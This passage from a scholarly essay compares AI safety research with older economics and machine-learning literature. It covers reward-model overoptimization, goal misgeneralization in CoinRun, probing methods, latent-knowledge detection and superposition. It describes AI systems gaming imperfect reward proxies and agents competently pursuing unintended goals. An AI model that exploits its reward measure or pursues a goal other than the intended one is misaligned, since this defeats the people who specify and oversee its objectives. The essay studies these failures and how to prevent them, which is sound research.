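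Manheim and Garrabrant come closest to the economics in their adversarial variant. They include the case in which a regulator uses an incentive to change what an agent wants, and they write the agent's new goal as the old goal plus the regulator's measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom had already analysed a situation of this kind in depth and worked out how strong the incentive should be. Manheim and Garrabrant's seven references include Goodhart, Campbell and a book on the cobra effect by the economist Horst Siebert, but neither Kerr nor Holmstrom and Milgrom. The omission does not show that they were unaware of the field. Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018) covers related ground, and he filed it under microeconomics with "perverse incentives" among its keywords. Still, if the taxonomy had cited Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, readers would have learned that economists had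 a theory of one variant.

### Measured curves of overoptimization

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI quantified how far one can push a measure before the goal suffers, which none of the work above, old or new, had done. They studied language models of the GPT-3 generation. Developers often train such a model with a *reward model*, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. Because the reward model is imperfect, training too hard for high scores makes the answers worse, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimization.

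To measure this, they needed to know the true quality of a great many answers, and asking people would have cost too much. They therefore used one large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy while recording the gold score. They used two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

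In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from where they started (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence). These curves fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

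Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that they estimated from the data, unrelated to the wage in the multitask model. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that value of $d$, the gold score is back where it began, and any more optimisation makes the answers worse than those of the untouched model. Larger proxy models had smaller values of $\beta$, so one could optimise against them for longer. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000 and then found that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

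They used Manheim and Garrabrant's variants to interpret the curves. Under simple assumptions about the error, the regressional variant alone makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never makes it fall. They therefore attributed the fall mainly to the extremal variant, in which the optimised answers no longer resemble those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy that has learned that longer answers are usually better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. A calculation that extends their formula under simplifying assumptions suggests that collecting fresh judgements in several rounds should raise the final score. This agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to keep updating the objective.

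The experiment used a gold model in place of a person, so it left out all the ways people's choices fail to reflect what they want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to exploit a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

Later researchers tested and extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging the answers. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, which suggests that the rise and fall is more robust than the exact formula. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that pushing a measure harder damages the goal if very large gaps between the two are common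 enough; otherwise it may only stop helping. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 experiment as its closest empirical predecessor. It notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect, and describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

Gao and colleagues cite Goodhart, Campbell and Hoskin but not Kerr or Holmstrom and Milgrom. The omission did little harm here, because no result in economics would have given them these curves. An employer cannot repeatedly return a workforce to its starting state, try a different strength of incentive each time, and compare the results with a known true value. The extreme version of the multitask model would even have misled them, because in that version the smallest bonus destroys all the value, while in their experiments moderate optimisation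 against a proxy improved the answers.

### What economists had already worked out

Economists had gone further on how to choose incentives when some goals cannot be measured. They knew that the best reward for one task depends on how well the employer can measure the others, that rewarding a measured task can help an unmeasured one if the two tasks make each other easier, and that changing how work is divided may help more than changing the pay. Manheim and Garrabrant, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and Gao and colleagues made little use of these results, although Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had explained the first in terms AI researchers would understand.

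It is hard to show that this held safety researchers back much. They independently reached one similar remedy, limiting how hard a system optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists papers on that approach going back to 2016. Gao and colleagues tested a penalty on moving away from the starting model and found that it worked much like stopping the training early. Both methods differ somewhat from what Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended, which was to weaken the reward for the measured task and leave the agent free to attend to the rest. Stopping early weakens the pressure on everything at once.

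The results on job design look more like a missed opportunity, and even Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield left them out when they summarised the multitask model. These results might suggest training separate systems for the work that developers can score and the work that they cannot. But the economists' case for separate jobs depends on a worker's limited attention, and developers can copy an AI system, so it does not run out of hours as an employee does. The neglect would count as a real loss only if someone showed that training one system on both kinds of work causes a similar conflict.

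AI safety papers have begun to cite the relevant earlier work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* cites Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 article and describes the problem of specifying rewards as closely related to the one they studied.

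## Goal misgeneralization and research on distribution shift

In goal misgeneralization, a system learns to earn a correct reward in training but competently pursues a different goal in new surroundings. Specification gaming and Goodhart's law, by contrast, concern objectives that fail to capture what people want. Safety researchers published the first experiments on goal misgeneralization in 2021. By then, statisticians and machine-learning researchers had spent at least two decades studying systems that fail when the data change, so a reader from those fields may ask whether goal misgeneralization is just a new term for distribution shift.

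### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the best-known experiment. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agent with the coin at a random place it could reach.

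The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward, and the agent had learned something close to "go right". The reward was specified correctly, since going right had never earned any points by itself.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, varying the share of training levels that had a randomly placed coin. When just 2% of levels had one, agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced misses further. An agent running to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident, so the researchers also estimated how often an agent that ignored the coin would collect it. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end of the level collected the coin slightly more often than that, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat.

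Shah, Varma and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) repeated the experiment at DeepMind and found no such influence. Their agent scored nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible. Agents trained with the coin at varying positions in the last fifth of the level learned to go to coins anywhere. But a little variety was not enough in another experiment, in which Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze and gradually widened the area where the cheese could appear. The agents continued to rely on its location until the area was quite large.

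### Following the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues designed most of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, but they found one in an agent from earlier research. This agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. It earned reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order sometimes accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it.

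Shah and colleagues then gave the agent an "anti-expert", a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, collected repeated penalties, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following the partner. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Both are failures under distribution shift, but Shah and colleagues count only the first as goal misgeneralization, because in the second the agent no longer acted competently.

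The two papers define the failure differently. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that a system takes through its environment. It may be an *agent*, which pursues some reward $R$, or a *device*, which follows some fixed rule $d$ that nobody optimised for a goal. The probability of the path under each explanation is an average over all the rewards or rules that they consider, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand:

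$$P(\tau\mid\text{agent})=\sum_R P(R)\,P(\tau\mid R)\qquad P(\tau\mid\text{device})=\sum_d P(d)\,P(\tau\mid d)$$

Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns little reward in the new environment and $P(\tau\mid\text{agent})$ is on average the larger of the two probabilities. Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on a small grid. A path that led straight to the goal's old position had a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent. For a path that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route, the probability was about 0.07. They wrote a program to generate these paths, so the test shows that the formula can separate the two kinds of failure, but not that it works on trained networks.

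Shah and colleagues' definition applies to any learning system. In the new setting, the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal but behave in a way that fits a different goal. By "capable" they provisionally mean that someone could quickly tune the system to do the task well. An agent that had lost the ability to reach coins could therefore meet Langosco and colleagues' definition but not this one. Their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

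### Covariate shift and reweighting

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analysed the case in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. CoinRun fits the description, because the coin moves but going to it remains correct. Shimodaira's remedy gives each training example $x$ a weight,

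$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

which is how common such an input will be in use divided by how common it was in training. A model trained on the weighted examples therefore concentrates on the inputs it will actually meet.

Suppose the coin is away from the end in 95% of the test levels. If the coin is at the end of every training level, $p_{\text{train}}$ is zero for those test levels and their weight is undefined. Changing the weights of the training levels doesn't help, because "go right" is correct in every one. Now suppose 2% of the training levels come from the test distribution, as in the successful CoinRun experiment. Going right fails on 95% of that 2%, or 1.9% of all training levels. Each of these levels has a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, so the weighted failure rate is 1.9% × 50 = 95%, the same as in testing. The calculation requires some overlap between the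 training and test levels, and an estimate of where coins will appear in use. A developer with that estimate could simply move the coins in training.

In Shimodaira's theory, the weights matter when a model is too simple to express the right answer everywhere and has to fit some inputs at the expense of others, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. The CoinRun network could express the right answer, since it learned to reach randomly placed coins after training on levels that included some. It failed because both rules fit its original training data equally well.

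### A bound on errors after a shift

Shai Ben-David and five colleagues, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), asked how badly a rule can do on new data. They proved that for every rule $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ of rules that a system could learn,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le \varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)+\lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the rule's error rate on the training distribution $S$ (the source), and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is its error rate on the new distribution $T$ (the target). The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of the two error rates that any single rule achieves. It is large only if no rule works well on both distributions.

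The middle term measures how far apart the two distributions are. For any two rules from the class, the rate at which they give different answers on the target may differ from the rate on the source. Half the divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of rules.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule that achieves $\lambda$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

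To apply the bound to CoinRun, one can treat each level as a single example and the place the agent goes to as its answer. This ignores the many actions the agent takes within a level, but it keeps what matters. "Go to the coin" is right everywhere, so $\lambda$ is zero. "Go right" makes no errors in training, so $\varepsilon_S$ is zero as well. The two rules agree on every training level and disagree on 95% of the test levels, so the middle term is at least 0.95. The bound is therefore at least 0.95 for both rules, although "go right" fails on about 95% of test levels and "go to the coin" never fails. Since no error rate can exceed 1, a limit that high rules out almost nothing, and it doesn't help tell the two rules apart.

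Adding 2% of random levels reduces the gap only from 0.95 to 0.931, because the rules then disagree on just 1.9% of the training levels. In the experiment, the same 2% greatly improved the agent's behaviour. The bound does not reflect this improvement because it covers the worst pair of rules in the class, whereas the agent's training only had to favour one rule over another.

### Learning what stays the same

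Other researchers tried to find a rule that still holds when conditions change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2016), compared data from several environments, such as different experimental conditions. If a set of variables contains all the direct causes of an outcome, the relation between them and the outcome should stay the same when something else in the system changes. Their method therefore looks for sets of variables that predict the outcome in the same way in every environment, and keeps the variables that all the sets share.

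Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, adapted the idea to networks that must work out their own variables from raw data such as images. The network turns each input into a set of features $\Phi$, and a classifier $w$ makes predictions from them. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes the method as a constrained problem, in which training minimises the total error over all the training environments $e$,

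$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

where $R^e$ is the error in environment $e$. The condition requires one classifier to be the best possible for those features in every environment at once.

If the coin is at the right-hand end in all the environments, being at the right-hand end satisfies this condition as well as the coin does, and the method cannot distinguish the two. If the coin is instead at the end in 99% of the levels in one environment and 90% in another, reaching the end predicts reward less reliably in the second environment, while reaching the coin predicts it perfectly in both, so the method can rule out position. CoinRun met neither requirement of the main guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues proved, which, according to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), holds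 for linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments.

### Agents that copy the wrong thing

All of this research was about prediction, but one older line of work was about systems that act. In imitation learning, a system learns from recordings of an expert. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found that such a system can learn to rely on something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them. In their example, a driving system learns to brake when it sees a dashboard light that comes on whenever the human driver brakes. This reproduces the recordings very well but is useless on the road. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe the general pattern as low error on the recorded data but poor performance once the system acts for itself.

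*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) summarises the remedy in three steps. The system first separates its observations into distinct factors. It then learns a policy that can work with any assumption about which factors matter, and finally acts in the environment to find out which assumption is right. Like moving the coin, the last step creates situations in which the competing explanations lead to different results. De Haan and colleagues saw the problem in natural settings but tested their remedy only in simpler synthetic ones.

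By 2020 machine-learning researchers also had two general terms for what happened in CoinRun. Geirhos and colleagues, in *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks*, used "shortcut" for a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. D'Amour and colleagues called a training process "underspecified" if it can produce many models that do equally well on the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. Anyone who applied that idea to CoinRun would have concluded that training could produce either rule, but would not have known which.

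### Is it only distribution shift?

In both safety papers, goal misgeneralization is a kind of distribution-shift failure. Langosco and colleagues call it a failure "out of distribution", and Shah and colleagues call it a subproblem of robustness, "whether described as distributional shift" or as underspecification or spurious correlation. The claim that it is *only* distribution shift goes further, because it implies that the narrower category adds nothing for someone who knows the older theory.

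An error rate counts both the agent with the upside-down view and the agent with the anti-expert as failures, without distinguishing between them. The first agent did roughly nothing and would earn a reward near zero, while the second used its skill to collect penalties. A more capable agent can do more damage if it has the wrong goal, but not if it simply breaks down. Retained competence therefore affects how bad a failure is, and neither Shimodaira's weights nor the 2010 bound measures it. Replacing the error rate with a loss that counts penalties would capture part of the difference, but a researcher would still have to examine what the agent was doing.

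The safety definitions address that by attributing a goal, which is the weaker part of the definitions. A critic can object that "the agent's goal was to go right" merely redescribes the fact that it went right. Some of Shah and colleagues' examples support the objection. They reinterpret older studies of image classifiers as cases of goal misgeneralization. One classifier tended to label a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, and they describe its misgeneralized goal as "detect rulers". This seems to add little to the older statement that the classifier relied on rulers. Another example is a language model that asked "What's 6?" when told to evaluate 6 + 2, because all the examples in its prompt had contained unknown quantities. A reader quoted in *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, a LessWrong discussion of their work, found it "sort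 of awkward" to say that a language model has goals and saw only faulty pattern-matching.

The formal definitions do not fully answer the critic. Langosco and colleagues concede that it is generally hard to choose which goals to consider beforehand, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. For CoinRun, they proposed a plausible goal without calculating anything. Shah and colleagues' definition lets a system's behaviour fit many goals at once. Langosco and colleagues write in one version of their paper that the CoinRun result "suggests" the agent had learned to move right, and in another that it "demonstrates" this. The main experiment supports only the more cautious wording, because the goals "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" predict the same behaviour on an ordinary level.

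In a further experiment, the researchers tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just heading right. They made the wall permeable, so that an agent heading right would pass through instead of stopping there. The agent passed through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But its *critic*, the component that estimated how much reward to expect from each position, gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. The critic and the component that chose the agent's actions had thus learned different wrong rules.

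In that experiment, attributing a goal did add technical content, because the rival goals implied different behaviour in a situation the agent had never met, and one prediction was wrong. Describing a classifier's goal as "detect rulers" could also add content if it led to a prediction that "relies on rulers" did not. The distinction is useful for agents that act over many steps, where knowing the goal may let a developer anticipate what the agent will do next. For a classifier that gives a single answer, attributing a goal mostly changes the vocabulary.

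Researchers outside the universities drew the distinction first, but sources differ on when. Langosco and colleagues thought that Hubinger and colleagues and Vladimir Mikulik, both in 2019, were perhaps the first to separate the two kinds of failure explicitly. A later safety paper credits a February 2018 blog post in which Paul Christiano distinguished "benign" failures, where a system stops being capable, from "malign" ones, where it capably pursues something unintended. Both dates fall well after Shimodaira's work and before the CoinRun experiment.

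### What the two papers cited

The two papers' bibliographies differ more than one might expect, given that the papers share a subject and Rohin Shah advised on the first.

| Older work | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (Shimodaira, 2000) | Not cited | Not cited |
| Bound for a changed distribution (Ben-David and others, 2010) | Not cited | Not cited |
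| Invariant causal prediction (2016) | Not cited | Not cited |
| Invariant risk minimization (2019) | Cited | Not cited |
| Causal confusion (2019) | Not cited | Not cited |
| Shortcut learning (2020) | Cited | Not cited |
| Underspecification (2020) | Cited | Cited |

Langosco and colleagues credit earlier work well. They devote a paragraph to earlier research on distribution shift and suggest that invariant predictors might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward. They also cite the 2009 book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, whose contributors include Shimodaira and Ben-David, so a reader who followed that reference would soon find the older theory. They credit a 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues for the comparison with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care about food and love.

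Shah and colleagues acknowledge the wider problem in a few lines. They refer readers to the section on distributional shift in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and take their image examples from the older literature. As possible remedies, they recommend more varied training data, models that defer to people when several plausible rules disagree, and a better understanding of which rules networks tend to learn. But they leave out invariance methods and the kind of deliberate intervention that de Haan and colleagues used.

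Of the omissions in both papers, the missing reference to causal confusion is the hardest to defend. De Haan and colleagues had already described agents that do well in training for the wrong reason, and had proposed a way to find the right one. The ideas are only partly the same, because imitation differs from learning by reward and a system that brakes at the wrong moments need not look competent, but one sentence could have explained this. There is little sign that the omission did any harm. The older results did not establish in advance what the CoinRun agent would do, and researchers applying the older theory would also have recommended the remedy that worked, which was to include a few levels with the coin elsewhere.

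Later writers can take the concept of goal misgeneralization from the safety literature alone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduces it through Shah and colleagues' paper, attributes it to training on limited data, and recounts the coin experiment as a "well-known toy example".

### Training against the worst case

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a training method that finds the informative levels by itself. In one of their environments, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. Levels with the cheese elsewhere show whether the mouse has learned to go to the cheese or to the corner. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, so if such levels are rare, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses very little reward.

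They made this precise with a theorem. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and training accepts any policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is no more than $\varepsilon$, some accepted policy pursues the wrong goal in use, though training won't necessarily produce that policy. For instance, with 1% of such levels and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training accepts it. If the cheese is always elsewhere in use, that mouse may lose nearly all the reward.

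Their alternative is based on *regret*, which is the difference between the reward that the best policy could earn in a level and the reward that the agent's policy $\pi$ does earn:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level and $V$ the expected reward. An adversary, a second part of the training program, chooses the levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains to make this maximum regret as small as possible. If a mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing levels with the cheese somewhere else. A second theorem guarantees that if training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable maximum regret, the agent will be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available levels. Unlike the 2010 bound, which failed on this point, this guarantee does not depend on how far the new distribution is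 from the old one.

Ordinary training on the corner maze led to the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing ones, five times the share that had sufficed in CoinRun. In a second maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods generalised correctly in the corner maze at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. But in a harder game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret from the agent's own best attempts, and the agent rarely did well enough by chance to show what was possible. The most flexible method worked in all three games with any share of distinguishing levels when it used exact regret, which the researchers could calculate only because their games were simple.

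When no training level had the cheese in a different place, the adversary had no such level to select, and Shimodaira's weights would likewise have no such example to multiply. A version of the adversary that could edit levels still succeeded, because it could move the cheese itself. Both approaches also give more weight to rare but important examples, although the adversary does so without an estimate of what the agent will encounter in deployment.

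Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not draw that connection. They take the minimax-regret rule from Leonard Savage's 1951 article on statistical decisions, compare goal misgeneralization with shortcut learning, and note that research on spurious correlations relies on assumptions similar to theirs. They do not cite work on covariate shift, the 2010 bound, invariant risk minimization or causal confusion. The bound would not have helped them, but a comparison with invariance methods would have been useful because those methods also use variation between environments to discard misleading cues.

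The new method also assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare levels that the adversary finds. This is easy to ensure in a maze, where the cheese is worth one point wherever it lies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a reward may be wrong in such unusual cases, and an adversary would then concentrate the agent's training on situations where its designers had thought least about what they wanted.

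## Probing, superposition and the NLP interpretability literature

Langosco and colleagues based most of their claims about their agent's goal on where it went. Interpretability researchers look for such information in a network's activations. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been doing this with language models for about five years when the mechanistic interpretability community turned to language in 2021. Some of the NLP researchers' complaints about that community concern particular papers, so readers can check them against those papers' bibliographies.

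### Why a probe's accuracy can mislead

A probe is a small classifier trained on another network's activations. To test whether a language model represents parts of speech, a researcher runs the model on sentences in which linguists have labeled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and records the activations $h$ for each word. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the label from $h$ alone, leaving the model unchanged. A linear probe, the simplest kind, scores each label by a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ and picks the label with the highest score. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations must contain information that helps predict parts of speech.

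*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes how probing began. By 2015, researchers were training linear classifiers on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. In 2016, two groups in NLP and one in computer vision independently extended this to the intermediate layers of networks, so independent rediscovery also occurred within the older fields.

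Hewitt and Liang doubted that a probe's high accuracy showed as much as people thought. A word's activations usually reveal which word it is, and a powerful probe can learn from its own training data that "dog" is a noun, whether or not the model represents nouns. To measure how much a probe learns this way, they invented *control tasks*. They gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always have tag 17. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

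They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with these results in per cent:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes looked equally good on the real task, but the larger ones did nearly as well on the nonsense control task. A second experiment tested whether probes could identify the word that each word depends on grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes, did not reliably help.

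Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and only 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the untrained network mostly helped the probe to recognise words, while the second layer provided information the model had learned.

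Other NLP researchers disputed the remedy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives each word only one tag, although a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the task looks little like language and rewards pure memorising. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations, which does not require tuning the probe for selectivity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.5% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. That made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. A safety researcher who had read these papers would have known that a probe needs a baseline, but would not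 have found an agreed one.

Yonatan Belinkov, an NLP researcher at the Technion, reviewed research on probing in *Computational Linguistics* in 2022. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) cites his review for the criticisms that many probing studies lacked proper baselines and that a probe gives an incomplete causal explanation, since a model may contain information it never uses.

### Contrast-consistent search

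In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a probe that could detect what a model internally treats as true, even when it writes something false, without using examples that people have labelled true or false. Ordinary probes need such labels, and people may be unable to provide them for the hardest questions.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes–no question into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No". It records the model's activations for both. From each it subtracts the average activations of all the statements with the same answer, which should remove the trace of the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. A linear probe then turns the activations into a probability $p$ that the statement is true, and training minimises the average over all questions of

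$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe that always outputs 0.5 also makes this term zero, but its second term is 0.25. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the first term is still zero and the second falls to 0.01.

On ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a linear probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. When Burns and colleagues put wrong answers to other questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly. They note that correct answers had a similar effect, so the model's accuracy may have fallen because the prompt was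 unusual, not because the answers in it were wrong.

Casper thought the approach promising and called his objections "nitpicks". He would have named the method contrastive probing and called it self-supervised, because it relies on pairs of true and false statements. He also complained that the paper did not engage with the probing literature, in which researchers had already trained probes without labels. Burns and colleagues call their classifier a probe and compare it with a supervised one, but they do not cite the 2016 papers, Hewitt and Liang, Belinkov's review or any other work on probing. Casper did not claim that anyone had used their loss function before, and it seems to have been a new way of training an existing kind of probe.

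Hewitt and Liang's problem hardly affects CCS, which has no labels to memorise. But a probe can also detect something that merely accompanies the property of interest, and the CCS loss does not rule this out. Suppose every question mentions what a character called Alice believes, so that exactly one statement in each pair agrees with her. A probe that detects agreement with Alice can give that statement a probability of 1 and the other 0. Its loss is then zero, the same as for a perfect detector of truth.

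Burns and colleagues did ask in what sense their method had found truth. They showed that a probe trained on one dataset often worked on quite different ones, which is evidence that it wasn't just detecting quirks of a single dataset. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) draws on a 2023 result to explain the remaining problem. CCS assumes that the most prominent difference left once the "Yes" and "No" are gone is knowledge, but it may be something else. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), another follow-up, cites one of the original 2016 probing papers. Reading the older literature might have prompted Burns and colleagues to include distracting features in their first experiments, though it would not have given them a solution.

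### Representation engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, try to read and change concepts such as honesty inside language models. To read a concept, they give the model between about 5 and 128 texts in a template that asks, for example, how truthful a statement is. They record the activations at the last word and take the differences between pairs of texts. The direction along which these differences vary most (their first principal component) is the *reading vector* $v$. The dot product of $v$ with the activations for a new text measures how strongly the concept is present. To change the model's behaviour, they can add $v$ to its activations or subtract it.

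On a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, three versions of the Llama 2 chat model averaged 32.3% under the standard scoring. Reading vectors for truthfulness scored 57% to 61%, depending on the texts used to find them. In another experiment, the model Vicuna refused only 16% of harmful requests under an automated attack. Strengthening its representation of harmfulness raised this to 83%, while the share of harmless requests it followed fell from 98% to 92%.

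Belinkov welcomed the paper on Twitter as important work, but added that it "fails to engage with a large body of work on these topics". The introduction supports his criticism, since Zou and colleagues write there that the study of representations across whole populations of neurons "currently has no analogue in machine learning". NLP researchers had been studying directions in the space of word vectors since 2013, and Zou and colleagues cite some of that research a page later. The related work section of the first version does not discuss probing classifiers, though a later version added citations on them.

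However, the first version's bibliography lists Belinkov's 2022 review, and the paper names linear probing as one way to find a direction. Belinkov's complaint was about the paper's engagement with earlier work rather than a missing reference.

Zou and colleagues also avoided one of the main errors that the review could have warned them about. They write that a reading vector shows only a correlation, and that a causal claim requires stimulating or suppressing the activity. When they subtracted a vector for memorised text, the share of famous quotations that a model completed word for word fell from 89.3% to 47.6%. Steering with a shuffled version of the vector left the share at 85.4%, as expected if the direction mattered. NLP researchers had published a similar test in 2021, which removed a property from a model's activations to see whether its predictions changed. The NLP researchers therefore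 lost some credit through the neglect, but Zou and colleagues still had a causal test.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Casper's longest example concerned the Circuits work, which Chris Olah and colleagues began at OpenAI and continued at Anthropic. They called a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

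For instance, three features can share two neurons if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring the negative values recovers the right answer. When the first two are both present at strength 1, each measures only 0.5, half its true strength. Superposition therefore works best when features are *sparse*, meaning that few are present at once.

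By Casper's account, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described the "entanglement" of representations among neurons in 2012, and a large literature on disentangling them had followed. A 1989 paper had studied how a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had used the very words "polysemous" and "superposition" for word vectors. The vector for "tie", they found, is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate meanings:

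$$v_{\text{tie}}\approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{clothing}}+\alpha_2 v_{\text{drawn match}}+\dots$$

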